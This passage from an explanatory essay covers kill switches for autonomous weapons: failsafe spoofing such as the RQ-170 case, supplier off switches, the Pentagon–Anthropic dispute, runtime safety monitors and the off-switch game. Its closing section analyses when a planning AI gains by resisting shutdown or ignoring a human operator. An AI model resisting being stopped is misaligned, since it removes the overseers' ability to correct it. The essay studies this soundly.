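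*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how the engineers then changed the software on the helicopter's mission computer, which communicated with the ground and handled the camera. A separate flight computer flew the helicopter. The mission computer had been running everything as one large program, and the engineers installed seL4 underneath it. seL4 is a microkernel, a small core program that controls what every other program on the computer may read or change. Researchers had proved mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of code behave as specified. One consequence is that a program can never gain more access than the designers gave it at the start.

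The engineers then divided the large program into compartments. They assumed that the camera software had flaws, so they left it in a compartment of its own and moved the radio and code-checking software outside it. Kathleen Fisher, who started the HACMS programme, describes the result in *Formal Methods at Scale* as two partitions, one with all the security-critical code and the other with the camera.

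In February 2017, the helicopter flew from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, while testers attacked it. They had all the code and documentation, and full control of the camera's compartment. They also used a virus on a USB stick plugged in during maintenance. The testers compromised some subsystems but could not affect the helicopter's safe flight, and the safety pilot never touched the controls. According to DARPA (2025), two test pilots were on board, which shows how much the team trusted the software.

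This was a demanding test, because the testers began with access that a real intruder would first have to gain. But it involved only one aircraft, and researchers had proved things about the microkernel and the boundaries between compartments without a complete proof that the whole helicopter was secure. The method also works less well if the arrangement of compartments changes during operation, or if safety depends on trusting a lot of complicated code.

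For a kill switch, it matters which properties the engineers set out to guarantee. In the small four-rotor drone that they used to develop the method, there were four:

- Only authenticated commands from the ground reach the flight computer.
- The secret keys don't leak.
- The flight computer receives no other messages.
- The camera software can't influence the flight.

None of these ensures that a genuine stop command will arrive. The engineers excluded jamming from the problem, and on the helicopter they accepted that an intruder in the networking software could alter messages. The helicopter rejects an altered command because it fails the code check, but the operator's order is still lost. HACMS therefore protects strongly against forged commands, including forged stop commands, but much less against the loss of a genuine stop command.

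Separating programs also does little about false information from outside, because even a perfectly isolated program can make a bad decision if its sensor data is false. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a kind of attack that threatens both drones protected by the HACMS approach and drones with software that monitors them in flight.

### Faking the reason to stop

A failsafe depends on such information, so an intruder can trigger it by faking the condition it responds to, without breaking into it. *Case Studies in Risk for UAS* notes that designers typically give drones a set of landing sites to use if they lose contact. An enemy can therefore make a drone leave by cutting off its contact.

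| Trigger | What the weapon does | What an enemy gains by faking the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Flies home | The weapon leaves the area |
| Lost link | Destroys itself | The owner loses the weapon |
| Outside its permitted area | Breaks off the attack | The target survives |
| No recognisable target | Flies to a crash point | The target survives |

One defence is to require two signs before the failsafe acts. A weapon might break off only if its satellite receiver and its inertial navigation both place it outside the permitted area. An enemy then has to falsify both readings, and inertial navigation uses no outside signal that could be faked. But if either system mistakenly places the weapon inside the area, the weapon will carry on when it should have stopped.

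Designers can also choose a failsafe that does little harm if an enemy triggers it. A shell that lands without exploding is a modest loss. An aircraft programmed to fly home and land is a bigger risk, because an enemy who can falsify its position may be able to choose where it lands. According to an Iranian engineer, Iran did this in 2011.

### The captured RQ-170

The RQ-170 Sentinel was a secret surveillance drone that the United States flew from Afghanistan. Iran got hold of one in early December 2011, about 140 miles inside its territory. Iranian officials first said their air defences had shot it down, according to Silicon UK, while the US military said its operators had lost control of it. Iran then showed the drone on television with a dented wing and banners hiding its underside.

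An engineer who said he was working on the captured drone gave a different account in the Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He said Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's communications, which made it switch to autopilot, and had then fed it false satellite positions so that it landed in Iran as if at its base. The landing site and the base were at nearly the same altitude, and he blamed the difference of a few metres for the damage to the drone's underside.

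If that is right, the specialists triggered the drone's lost-link failsafe and falsified the information the failsafe relied on, so they never had to break the encryption on the drone's controls.

American officials rejected the story, and one scoffed at it to Fox News. In *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?*, Goldsmith (2011) also doubted it. The head of the US Air Force, General Norton Schwartz, later said Iran had not caused the loss. SecurityWeek's *Air Force Says Iran Didn't Down Captured Drone* reports that investigators had looked at a combination of pilot error and technical malfunction. The Air Force said it knew the cause but would not release it.

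Outside evidence doesn't settle the matter. In June 2012, University of Texas researchers took over the navigation of a civilian drone in New Mexico by sending it false satellite signals. UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* says the loss over Iran had highlighted the fear of such attacks but hadn't proved it justified. The test shows that false signals can divert a drone. However, Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace* points out that civilian satellite signals are unencrypted, unlike military ones. The Iranian engineer said that getting past the lost drone's protected satellite navigation had been no harder than hacking Google's security certificates, which he said Iran had also done. Some Western specialists thought his account plausible.

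The drone's good condition fits the engineer's story better than Iran's first claim that it had shot the drone down. But a malfunction could also explain it, since an aircraft that loses contact can fly on under its autopilot and come down fairly gently. The engineer was anonymous, and both countries had reasons to mislead. Iran gained prestige from claiming a hijacking, and the United States would not want to confirm a weakness in its drones. The hijacking remains unproven, and a malfunction is at least as likely.

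Whatever the cause, the drone's failsafes did not stop Iran from getting it. The Revolutionary Guard soldiers who reached it knew it might destroy itself, but according to the engineer, they "were so excited they could not stay away."

### A button that anyone may press

Factories let anyone stop a dangerous machine. Under the international standard ISO 13850, a person must be able to trigger an emergency stop with one action, such as hitting a red button on a yellow background. The stop must be available at all times and override everything else the machine is doing. The button stays in after someone presses it, and releasing it must not restart the machine.

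The standard allows a machine to be stopped either by cutting power to its moving parts immediately or by using that power to brake in a controlled way and then cutting it. The first resembles cutting a missile's engine and the second resembles sending the missile to a crash point, except that in a factory both normally end with the machine standing still.

This works because almost everyone near a factory machine wants it to be safe, and a false stop loses only some production. People near a weapon's target include the enemy, who would press the button every time. Requiring a secret code would stop both the enemy and bystanders from using the button, and if every civilian knew the code, the enemy would soon learn it. Also, nobody can reach a button on a weapon in flight.

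An army can still use emergency stops where only its own people have access, for example on a ground robot during training. Before combat, it would have to remove or lock them.

Someone who can interfere with a weapon also can't necessarily stop it safely. GAO describes one system that kept out remote users but not people with physical access, including what the Pentagon calls "near-siders", such as a visitor touring a warship. In some tests, just scanning a system shut parts of it down, and the testers had to abandon one test because the scan had made it unsafe. An untrained person with a laptop might well break something in a weapon, but could not know which part would fail or what the rest would do next.

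Armed forces and American policy on autonomous weapons both assume that trained operators will handle the weapons. GAO's tests suggest that even those operators need better training and tools to deal with a hacker. An untrained person has practically no chance of deliberately shutting down a hacked weapon and runs a considerable risk of getting hurt in the attempt.

### Why nobody should open a weapon on the ground

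Designers expect an enemy to try removing the guidance by hand once the weapon has landed, in order to copy the technology or look for weaknesses. To make a captured weapon harder to study or reuse, they add anti-tamper measures such as encrypting the software, sealing the electronics and erasing secret keys when someone opens the case. A bystander can't tell from these measures whether the warhead is safe, and opening the case may trigger a mechanism they don't know about.

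Removing the guidance wouldn't make the weapon safe, because it would still have its fuze and warhead. The Norwegian tests on unarmed bomblets showed that even experts can't rely on how a weapon looks. Cutting the power is no safer for someone who doesn't know the design, since some fuzes have their own power supply and others need no power.

Official advice to civilians is therefore short. The US military teaches it as "Recognize, Retreat, Report", which means noticing that an object may be explosive, moving away without touching it, and telling the authorities where it is. Ukraine's emergency service gives much the same instructions for drones and missiles that have come down. The advice is the same even if the weapon contains a computer or its propeller has stopped.

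A report can also help while a weapon is still in the air. Since 2022, Ukrainians have been able to use a phone app called ePPO to report a passing missile or drone to air defence crews. A user points the phone towards it and presses a button. The app prompts users to identify themselves, which makes false reports harder, and a false report can at worst mislead the crews for a while. Anyone may press this button because it only sends information to people who can act on it and doesn't control a weapon.

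### Permission that runs out

Another approach, which needs nothing from bystanders, lets the weapon keep attacking only while an authorised operator keeps renewing its permission. The operator's console sends a renewal at regular intervals, and each valid one restarts a timer on board the weapon. If the timer runs out, the weapon breaks off the attack, prevents its fuze from firing or ends its flight.

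The 1907 rule on drifting mines already set a time limit, and renewable permission adds a way to restart it. Test ranges do something similar when they end a flight after losing the continuous signal from the ground.

The main advantage of renewable permission is that an intruder can't defeat it just by blocking messages. In the HACMS design, an operator's stop command could get lost, whereas a lost renewal moves the weapon closer to stopping. To keep the weapon attacking, an intruder has to forge a valid renewal or disable the timer. Each renewal therefore needs authentication and a number or time that prevents anyone from replaying an old one. Like any other stop path, the timer needs to be independent of the guidance computer, so that hacking that computer doesn't also disable the timer.

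The difficult choice is how long the timer should run. Suppose a drone flies for ten minutes at 50 metres per second, its operator's console sends a renewal every second, and each renewal has a 10 per cent chance of getting lost at random. With a limit of *k* seconds, the drone stops after *k* losses in a row. A run of losses that long can begin after any of about 600 messages, so the expected number of false stops is roughly

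600 × 0.9 × 0.1ᵏ

where 0.9 is the chance that the message before the run got through.

| Limit on the timer | Chance of a false stop during the flight | Distance flown after permission ends |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | About 42 per cent | Up to 150 m |
| 5 seconds | About 1 in 190 | Up to 250 m |
| 10 seconds | About 1 in 19 million | Up to 500 m |

Lengthening the timer from three seconds to five removes nearly all the false stops, but the weapon travels another 100 metres before it stops. Lengthening it to ten seconds adds little practical benefit. An operator who wants a faster stop can still send an ordinary abort command and rely on the timer only if that command doesn't arrive.

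These figures hold only if messages get lost at random. An enemy who jams the link can block every renewal for as long as the jammer works. With a ten-second limit, ten seconds of jamming stops the drone. A ten-minute limit would let this drone finish its flight despite the jamming, but its operator could no longer stop it by withholding permission.

The permission also has to come from a person who is paying attention. Railways have long used a similar device, a pedal that the driver must keep pressed or the train will brake. On 31 January 2003, a driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack, and the weight of his legs held the pedal down. The train left the track at high speed, and he and six passengers died.

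Renewals sent automatically by a program would be as empty a form of consent as that pedal. Asking a person to confirm each one isn't much better if there are many weapons. An operator responsible for 20 drones, each needing a renewal every ten seconds, would have to approve two a second. It would make more sense for the console to keep the link alive automatically and ask the operator for a separate, short-lived permission before each attack.

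Renewable permission suits weapons whose owner can tolerate a failed attack, such as a loitering drone over a town where civilians are still leaving. It is much harder to accept for an interceptor defending that town, because a few seconds without contact would let an incoming missile through.

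## From 2014: off switches held by the supplier

Permission that expires could also keep stolen weapons from being used. In June 2014, Islamic State fighters took the Iraqi city of Mosul and captured the American equipment of three Iraqi army divisions, including Humvees, helicopters and Abrams tanks. They soon used it to take the Mosul Dam from Kurdish troops. The United States later bombed weapons it had supplied and sent new ones to the Kurds.

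Jonathan Zittrain, who directed a Harvard research centre on the internet and society, responded in Scientific American with *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*. He proposed that tanks, aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles given to allies should have a remote off switch, like the one iPhones already had in case of theft.

Such a switch is easier to make safe than an abort command, because a disabled tank stays where it is and a missile that won't launch endangers nobody. But a helicopter's lock should act only at start-up, so that permission never runs out in mid-air.

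### Who would hold the switch

Zittrain's simplest proposal was to give the weapon's owner control of the switch. The Iraqi government could then have disabled its own lost tanks, and no buyer would have to trust a foreign power. But this only works if the owner's government survives. When the Afghan government collapsed in August 2021, the Taliban took over its ministries and its American equipment, and would probably have found the switch in one of the ministries.

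A switch held by the seller would still work if the buyer collapsed. Zittrain wrote that it would turn weapons into "a service rather than a product". He expected many buyers to go elsewhere, though some might find that only the United States would sell to them.

His third candidate was the UN Security Council, which would have to vote before anyone could use the switch. He admitted that China or Russia would usually veto this, but thought the Council might agree about a group like the Islamic State, which was already under an arms embargo. Even then, a switch that requires a vote would help little in the first days after a theft, and the five states with a veto could always veto any attempt to switch off their own weapons.

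### An expiry date for a tank

Zittrain suggested giving each weapon an expiry date, which satellites would regularly extend by sending a coded renewal. If someone reported the weapon stolen, the renewals would stop and it would expire.

He proposed digital signatures to authenticate the renewals. The sender signs each message with a secret key, and the weapon carries a different, public key that can check a signature but cannot produce one, so thieves who take the tank apart won't find the key needed to renew it. Frankel's nuclear missiles, by contrast, would have carried a copy of the destruct code. Each renewal should also name one weapon, so nobody can use it for another tank.

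The length of the permission decides how long thieves can use what they take. Mosul fell on 10 June 2014 and the dam on 7 August, 58 days later. Suppose that each weapon had a 90-day permission, that it received a new one only when the old one ended, and that these dates were spread evenly. The share still working at the dam would have been

(90 − 58) / 90 ≈ 36 per cent

None would have worked with 30-day permissions, and 84 per cent would have worked with one-year permissions. This assumes the thieves could not bypass the lock, but it shows that even a slow switch might have mattered in the case that prompted the proposal.

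Zittrain also mentioned an analyst's idea of using satellite positioning to make Stinger anti-aircraft missiles work only in Syria. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Kill Switches for Weapons* (2014), a blog post about the proposal, pointed out that satellite jammers cost as little as a few hundred dollars. If the missile won't fire without a signal, the Syrian army can disable it by jamming, but if it will, a terrorist can take it to New Jersey and use a jammer to get around the restriction.

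The same reader asked what would power the clock in a missile that may spend twenty years switched off in a bunker. The clock could have its own battery, but someone would have to replace it. Alternatively, the missile could require new permission each time it is switched on, but that would need a working link just when the missile is needed. Expiry dates are better suited to vehicles that soldiers run every week.

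### Failure in battle, discovery and trust

Zittrain acknowledged that tanks start without a key because crews lose keys in battle, and armies would rather risk theft than have a crew unable to start its tank. But he argued that keys were 1949 technology and that electronic renewal could happen without the crew doing anything.

That solves the problem of lost keys, but not the problem of a fault that affects every vehicle. Suppose renewal fails for one vehicle in 1,000 each month. An army with 2,000 vehicles loses two a month, far fewer than it loses to ordinary breakdowns. But the army loses all 2,000 if the office that signs the renewals stops working for longer than the permission lasts.

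An enemy might also learn how the switch works. In Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?*, Zittrain argued that with an expiry date a hacker could at most keep a stolen weapon running, and could not disable one its owner still held. He is right about forged messages, but an enemy could still disable the weapon by blocking genuine renewals. To do that, a jammer would have to keep a tank cut off for weeks, which is much harder than interrupting a drone's link for ten seconds. A separate "off" command would be more dangerous because an enemy might learn it, a fear that helped keep destruct receivers off American nuclear missiles.

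Zittrain conceded that people who hold a weapon can probably break its lock eventually. He thought designers should ask how much time and effort this takes. One of the blog's readers objected that a switch would surprise an enemy only once, after which every army would learn to remove it. A mechanic may be able to remove the switch from an old tank with simple wiring in an afternoon, but it would take much longer on a weapon that needs its software for almost everything it does, especially one with anti-tamper protection.

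Popular Science also asked why an ally should trust the seller. Zittrain answered that buyers already can't be sure their weapons contain no secret switch, and that with an announced one they at least know the terms. However, a seller that announces one switch could still install a second in secret.

He worried more that a government might hand out more weapons if it believed it could switch them off later. If the locks then turned out to be easy to break, the world would be worse off than before. This seems the most serious of his concessions, because sellers would decide to supply the weapons long before anyone tested the locks in a war.

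### The F-35 dispute of 2025

A reader of the 2014 blog post named the American F-35 as a weapon so dependent on software that bypassing a kill switch might be useless. The reader also asked which country would buy a jet that the United States could disarm. By 2025, about twenty countries flew the F-35 or had ordered it.

In March 2025, the United States suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week. President Trump was also saying that he wanted Greenland, a territory of Denmark, which had bought American F-35 fighters. European politicians began to ask whether Washington could turn off their F-35s. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German maker of military electronics, told the newspaper Bild that a kill switch in the F-35 was more than a rumour. He also said it would be easier to ground the jets by denying access to the system that plans their missions. He gave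 no technical evidence of a switch, and Hensoldt supplies equipment for a competing fighter, the Eurofighter.

The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme said the jet had no kill switch. The Belgian chief of defence said it was not remote-controlled, and the Swiss defence ministry said Switzerland could use it without American permission. All of them had reasons to defend the purchase. Buyers can't fully check these claims because the United States has kept the jet's source code from its partners.

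No public evidence has appeared that exported F-35s contain a hidden off command, and there is good reason to doubt that they do. The United States flies more F-35s than anyone else, with largely the same software, so an enemy who discovered such a command in an exported jet might be able to use it against American ones.

It is undisputed that the aircraft depend on American support, so the supplier can weaken a fleet in several ways without sending a command to any aircraft.

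| What the supplier withholds | Effect on the buyer's jets | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Jets not yet delivered | They never arrive | At once |
| Spare parts | They stop flying one by one | Weeks to months |
| Updated data on enemy radars | They fly, but recognise new threats less well | As the enemy changes its equipment |
| Software fixes | Faults remain, and the jets may not be able to carry new weapons | Months to years |

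The United States used the first of these against Turkey in 2019. Because Turkey had bought a Russian air defence system, the United States expelled it from the F-35 programme and kept the jets already built for it. Parts shortages can ground jets even when nobody intends it. GAO found that F-35s were unable to fly nearly 30 per cent of the time between May and November 2018 because of missing parts.

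Suppose, as an invented example, that a country with 40 working jets loses its supply, and that each month 5 per cent of the jets still flying need a part nobody can replace. After *n* months, the number left is

40 × 0.95ⁿ

which gives about 22 after a year and 12 after two. Mechanics can slow the decline by taking parts from grounded jets, and a buyer that expects trouble can stock up.

The United States cut off support for Iran's F-14 fighters after the 1979 revolution, but Iran kept some of them flying for decades with smuggled, home-made and salvaged parts. The F-14 is an older jet with less software, so it was probably easier to maintain without American support than an F-35 would be.

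A hidden command could ground the buyer's fleet on the first morning of a war, while a parts embargo leaves the buyer months to negotiate or find another source. That delay also makes an embargo less useful for preventing misuse. Withholding parts can't stop an air raid that is already under way, and the buyer can keep bombing the wrong people for as long as the jets can fly.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

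In 2026, the Pentagon raised this concern as a buyer, accusing the American company Anthropic of being able to disable Claude while the armed forces were using it. Claude is a general-purpose language model that can analyse documents, write code and carry out tasks on a computer. The case did not concern a weapon's guidance unit, and switching Claude off would not have stopped a missile in flight.

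American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms for military customers prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded a contract allowing "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026. One reason it gave was that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. Days later, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. He used two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the label in two courts.

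In its March filing, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the government argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "before or during ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines. The government also said the Pentagon did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement.

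Part of the suspicion arose after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon the company had no objection to that use, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

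Anthropic answered the technical claim in April. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) told the federal appeals court in Washington that the company had "no back door or remote kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed Claude on its classified systems, and could not log in, see how people were using the model, or change it. A deployed model stays the same until the customer replaces it with a new one, which the government can test first. Michael had submitted a statement describing ways Anthropic could still affect a model after delivery, and mentioned engineers with security clearances. The company replied that these engineers would have access only with the Pentagon's permission and would work under its supervision.

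### Two courts, two answers

The California case ended first. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She found it undisputed that the company had no access to deployed models. The government had also changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael had warned that the company might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later, in his next statement, he discussed only the risk of updates, and government lawyers later argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version.

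Lin replied that many suppliers could hide something in an update, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind. She saw no reason to think that a company openly arguing over contract terms would turn to secret sabotage, and found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism.

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered the kill-switch argument by reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". The majority held that this law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function,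 even with good intentions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers only deliberate and deceptive acts, not a supplier that openly enforces its terms.

Although the two rulings had conflicting results, they disagree mainly about whether control over the next version counts as a risk under the law. Neither depends on Anthropic being able to shut down a model in use. Of the two concerns in the F-35 dispute, a hidden command and slow dependence on the supplier, only the second remained at issue. Anthropic's technical account looks convincing for a model running inside a closed government network, partly because the government stopped arguing the opposite in California. The worry about updates is reasonable, since tests can miss a fault that appears only in rare conditions, but it applies to every company that supplies such models.

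The designation under the second law therefore remained in force in late November 2026, although the California ruling had set aside the one under the first. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

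### A brake the supplier doesn't have

Whether a supplier can switch off a model depends more on where the model runs than on who made it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse the next request, and a government can order it to do so. Zittrain warned in 2014 that governments can command the companies that control our devices. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models. The US government may therefore be able to cut off a foreign army that uses an American model over the internet.

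On the Pentagon's classified networks, the supplier has no such control. This reassures commanders, who don't want to lose a tool mid-battle because an executive disapproves or a hacker has stolen a password, but it also removes one outside check on misuse. Anthropic's limits on military use exist only in the contract. If an officer used Claude for something the contract forbids, the company probably wouldn't know. Even if it found out, it could only complain, go to court or refuse to supply the next version.

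A remote switch would be a poor way to stop misuse in any case. To use it sensibly, company staff would have to watch secret operations and judge them within minutes. Stopping one unlawful use might also cut off soldiers who were using the same model lawfully. Few governments would give a private company that role, and citizens might not want it to have it either. Military lawyers, legislators and courts are better placed to judge misuse, though some of them will hear of it only afterwards.

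A supplier has more influence before delivery, when it trains the model and negotiates the terms. The September ruling weakens that influence. Henderson warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

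## From 2015: stopping guidance software that has learned its behaviour

A supplier can train a model without being able to list everything the model has learned. In older guidance software, an engineer can look for the rule that caused a wrong turn, but a neural network contains no such rule. Training only adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs fit the examples or score well in simulation.

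Such a network can misjudge a target while all its parts work normally, so there is no fault to trigger a failsafe. Software that plans ahead raises a separate problem, which AI researchers described mathematically in 2015. If the software scores plans by how much of the mission they complete, being stopped lowers the score, so a plan that prevents the stop may score highest. This problem is so far mostly theoretical, whereas misjudgement is a practical problem for weapons already in use.

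Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. This is an illustration, not a documented case from a war, but steep drops in performance outside the training conditions are well known in civilian AI. The network still gives an answer, so the weapon appears to the operator to have found its target.

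### A simple monitor beside a complicated controller

Engineers can rarely prove that a large neural network will always behave safely. Run-time assurance avoids the need for such a proof by using a simple monitor, which checks the learned controller while it runs and switches to a verified backup controller before the system crosses a safety limit.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which the monitor was overseeing a human pilot. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another jet, radioed three times for the student to recover, but the student was unconscious and could not carry out this stop command. At about the third call, the student's jet automatically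 rolled its wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The monitor in that jet keeps calculating the path a pull-up would take, and acts when this path is about to meet the ground. It must act before the aircraft breaks a limit, because afterwards it may be too late to recover, just as no brakes can save a car that is two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour.

For a missile flying straight at the edge of its permitted area at 250 metres per second, the backup might be a turn at three times the acceleration of gravity, with a radius of about 2,120 metres. If the system needs half a second to react, the monitor must hand over at a distance of at least

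d = r + v × t = 2,120 + 250 × 0.5 ≈ 2,250 metres

which is nine seconds before the missile would cross the edge. The backup also needs somewhere to go. An aircraft can circle, but a missile has to reach a safe state before its fuel runs out, so the monitor must act while a crash point is still within range.

The F-16's designers worried a lot about false stops, and ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The engineers used the results to decide that the system should act with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off, which they can do. Commanders whose missiles kept breaking off for no visible reason would probably react the same way.

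The monitor does not depend on how the main controller works. Engineers can therefore retrain a network without verifying the monitor again, which is an advantage when software changes often.

### Trials on a fighter jet and a satellite

In September 2024, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a monitor on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for trying out flight software. Their system doesn't switch abruptly to the backup, which is a level 180-degree turn. It mixes the pilot's commands with the backup's, and the backup's share is

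λ = e^(−βh)

where *h* is the remaining safety margin and β sets how sharply the share rises. With β = 1, the backup has about 5 per cent of the control at a margin of 3, 37 per cent at a margin of 1, and all of it when the margin reaches zero.

The pilot tried to break the limits: a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a boundary on the map, and a load of between 0.2 and 4 times the force of gravity (g). The system passed all 14 test points in five flights, and the jet never crossed the height limits or the boundary. It did exceed the load limits by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded less neatly than those in the simplified model. The jet also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a height limit.

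These are good results, though Singletary runs a company that develops such software. The monitor supervised a human pilot, not a learned controller. Much of the result should carry over because the monitor treats commands from both the same way, but a network might produce odd sequences of commands that no pilot would try. AI agents can also fly VISTA in live air combat exercises, but *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the aircraft has no real-world sensors and meets no uncooperative enemies, so its flights do not test whether software can recognise a target.

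*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller that has flown on a small satellite. The controller had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of an assigned direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. Before the flight test, the team ran thousands of simulations, ten tests on the flight processor and eight that added attitude-control hardware. The processor tests exposed an error in how the software calculated its pointing commands.

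In orbit, the Sun moved towards the assigned direction, and the network correctly turned the sensor away. As a result, the network no longer met the pointing requirement from about 1,250 seconds. A "watchdog", a statistical model that predicts the network's performance from its internal signals, predicted a decline from about 900 seconds, almost six minutes earlier.

A missile at 250 metres per second would fly 87 km in that time. But the Sun moves slowly and predictably, and the team's simulations had covered similar situations. The watchdog also scores how unfamiliar each situation is, and that score stayed low throughout. The trial shows that a watchdog can forecast a kind of trouble already covered in simulation, but not how well it would handle an unfamiliar one. The tests also left out sensing and perception, the stage at which a weapon's network would misjudge a target.

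### Why height is easier to check than a target

A monitor checks height by comparing an altimeter reading with a limit set before the flight. It can also predict the next few seconds from the laws of motion, and it doesn't need the learned network for either task.

No instrument measures whether a vehicle is a lawful target. A monitor would need its own recogniser, and a second network trained on similar pictures would probably make many of the same mistakes. Whether the target is lawful may also depend on facts that no picture shows, such as whether a lorry that carried ammunition yesterday is carrying refugees today.

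Researchers working on self-driving cars have begun to check more than the vehicle's immediate safety. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier monitors mainly covered collisions, road edges and whether a manoeuvre was possible. It adds checks on whether the car can still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. These are all places and quantities that a computer can look up, and a car could still pass every check while driving to the wrong address.

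A watchdog that raises an alarm at unfamiliar images would help somewhat. In a hypothetical example, a recogniser picks the wrong target in 20 of 1,000 attacks, and the alarm goes off for 80 per cent of the wrong targets and 5 per cent of the right ones.

| | Alarm stops the attack | Attack goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target (20) | 16 | 4 |
| Right target (980) | 49 | 931 |

Three out of four stops would be false, and four wrong attacks would still happen. An army might accept this over a town but not over a tank column in open country. The alarm also detects only unfamiliar images, not mistakes, so it doesn't go off when a farmer's pick-up looks just like the military pick-ups in the training pictures.

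A monitor can still limit where a mistake happens by keeping the weapon within a set area, height range and time. Before launch, someone has to make sure the area contains nothing the weapon must not hit.

### When being stopped lowers the score

A planning system predicts the outcomes of its possible actions, scores each outcome, and picks the action with the highest expected score, which is the average weighted by probability. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Such a system can resist being stopped without having a survival instinct, because being stopped can keep it from reaching a high-scoring outcome.

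*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, presents a simple model of the problem. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human, but is unsure what U is. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or presses the off switch.

A faultless human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)], where E means the expected value given what the robot knows. Without the human, the robot can only act or switch off according to the average, which is worth max(E[U], 0). Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U and never smaller than 0,

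E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

A robot whose score is the human's own benefit therefore never gains by disabling the switch, provided that the human makes no mistakes.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.95 and −40 with probability 0.05. Acting at once is worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5

and waiting for a faultless human is worth 9.5, because the human prevents the bad outcome. Now let the human make the wrong choice with probability *e*, whichever outcome lies ahead. Waiting is then worth

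0.95 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.05 × 40 × e = 9.5 − 11.5e

| Human's error rate | Value of waiting | Value of acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 8.35 | 7.5 |
| 17.4% | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 25% | 6.6 | 7.5 |

The machine gains by ignoring the human once *e* exceeds 2/11.5, or about 17 per cent.

Most of this comes from false stops. Good actions that the human wrongly blocks account for 9.5 of the 11.5 points that multiply *e*, and bad actions that the human wrongly allows account for the other 2. The machine would always gain by waiting for a human who sometimes misses a bad action but never blocks a good one. Near civilians, a commander would often want an operator to abort whenever in doubt, but such an operator gives this kind of machine the strongest reason to act alone.

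The machine's confidence matters just as much. If it puts the chance of a good outcome at 99.5 per cent instead of 95, the limit on the human's error rate falls from 17 per cent to about 2. A planner that relies on an overconfident recogniser would therefore be least likely to wait in some of the cases where a person most needs to step in.

A machine is sometimes right to ignore a human who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. They also find that designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as unsure as possible about what the human wants, because that makes it less useful.

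Their model assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls that model's assumptions about beliefs and errors typically unrealistic, and works out the robot's best choice for any combination of beliefs and errors.

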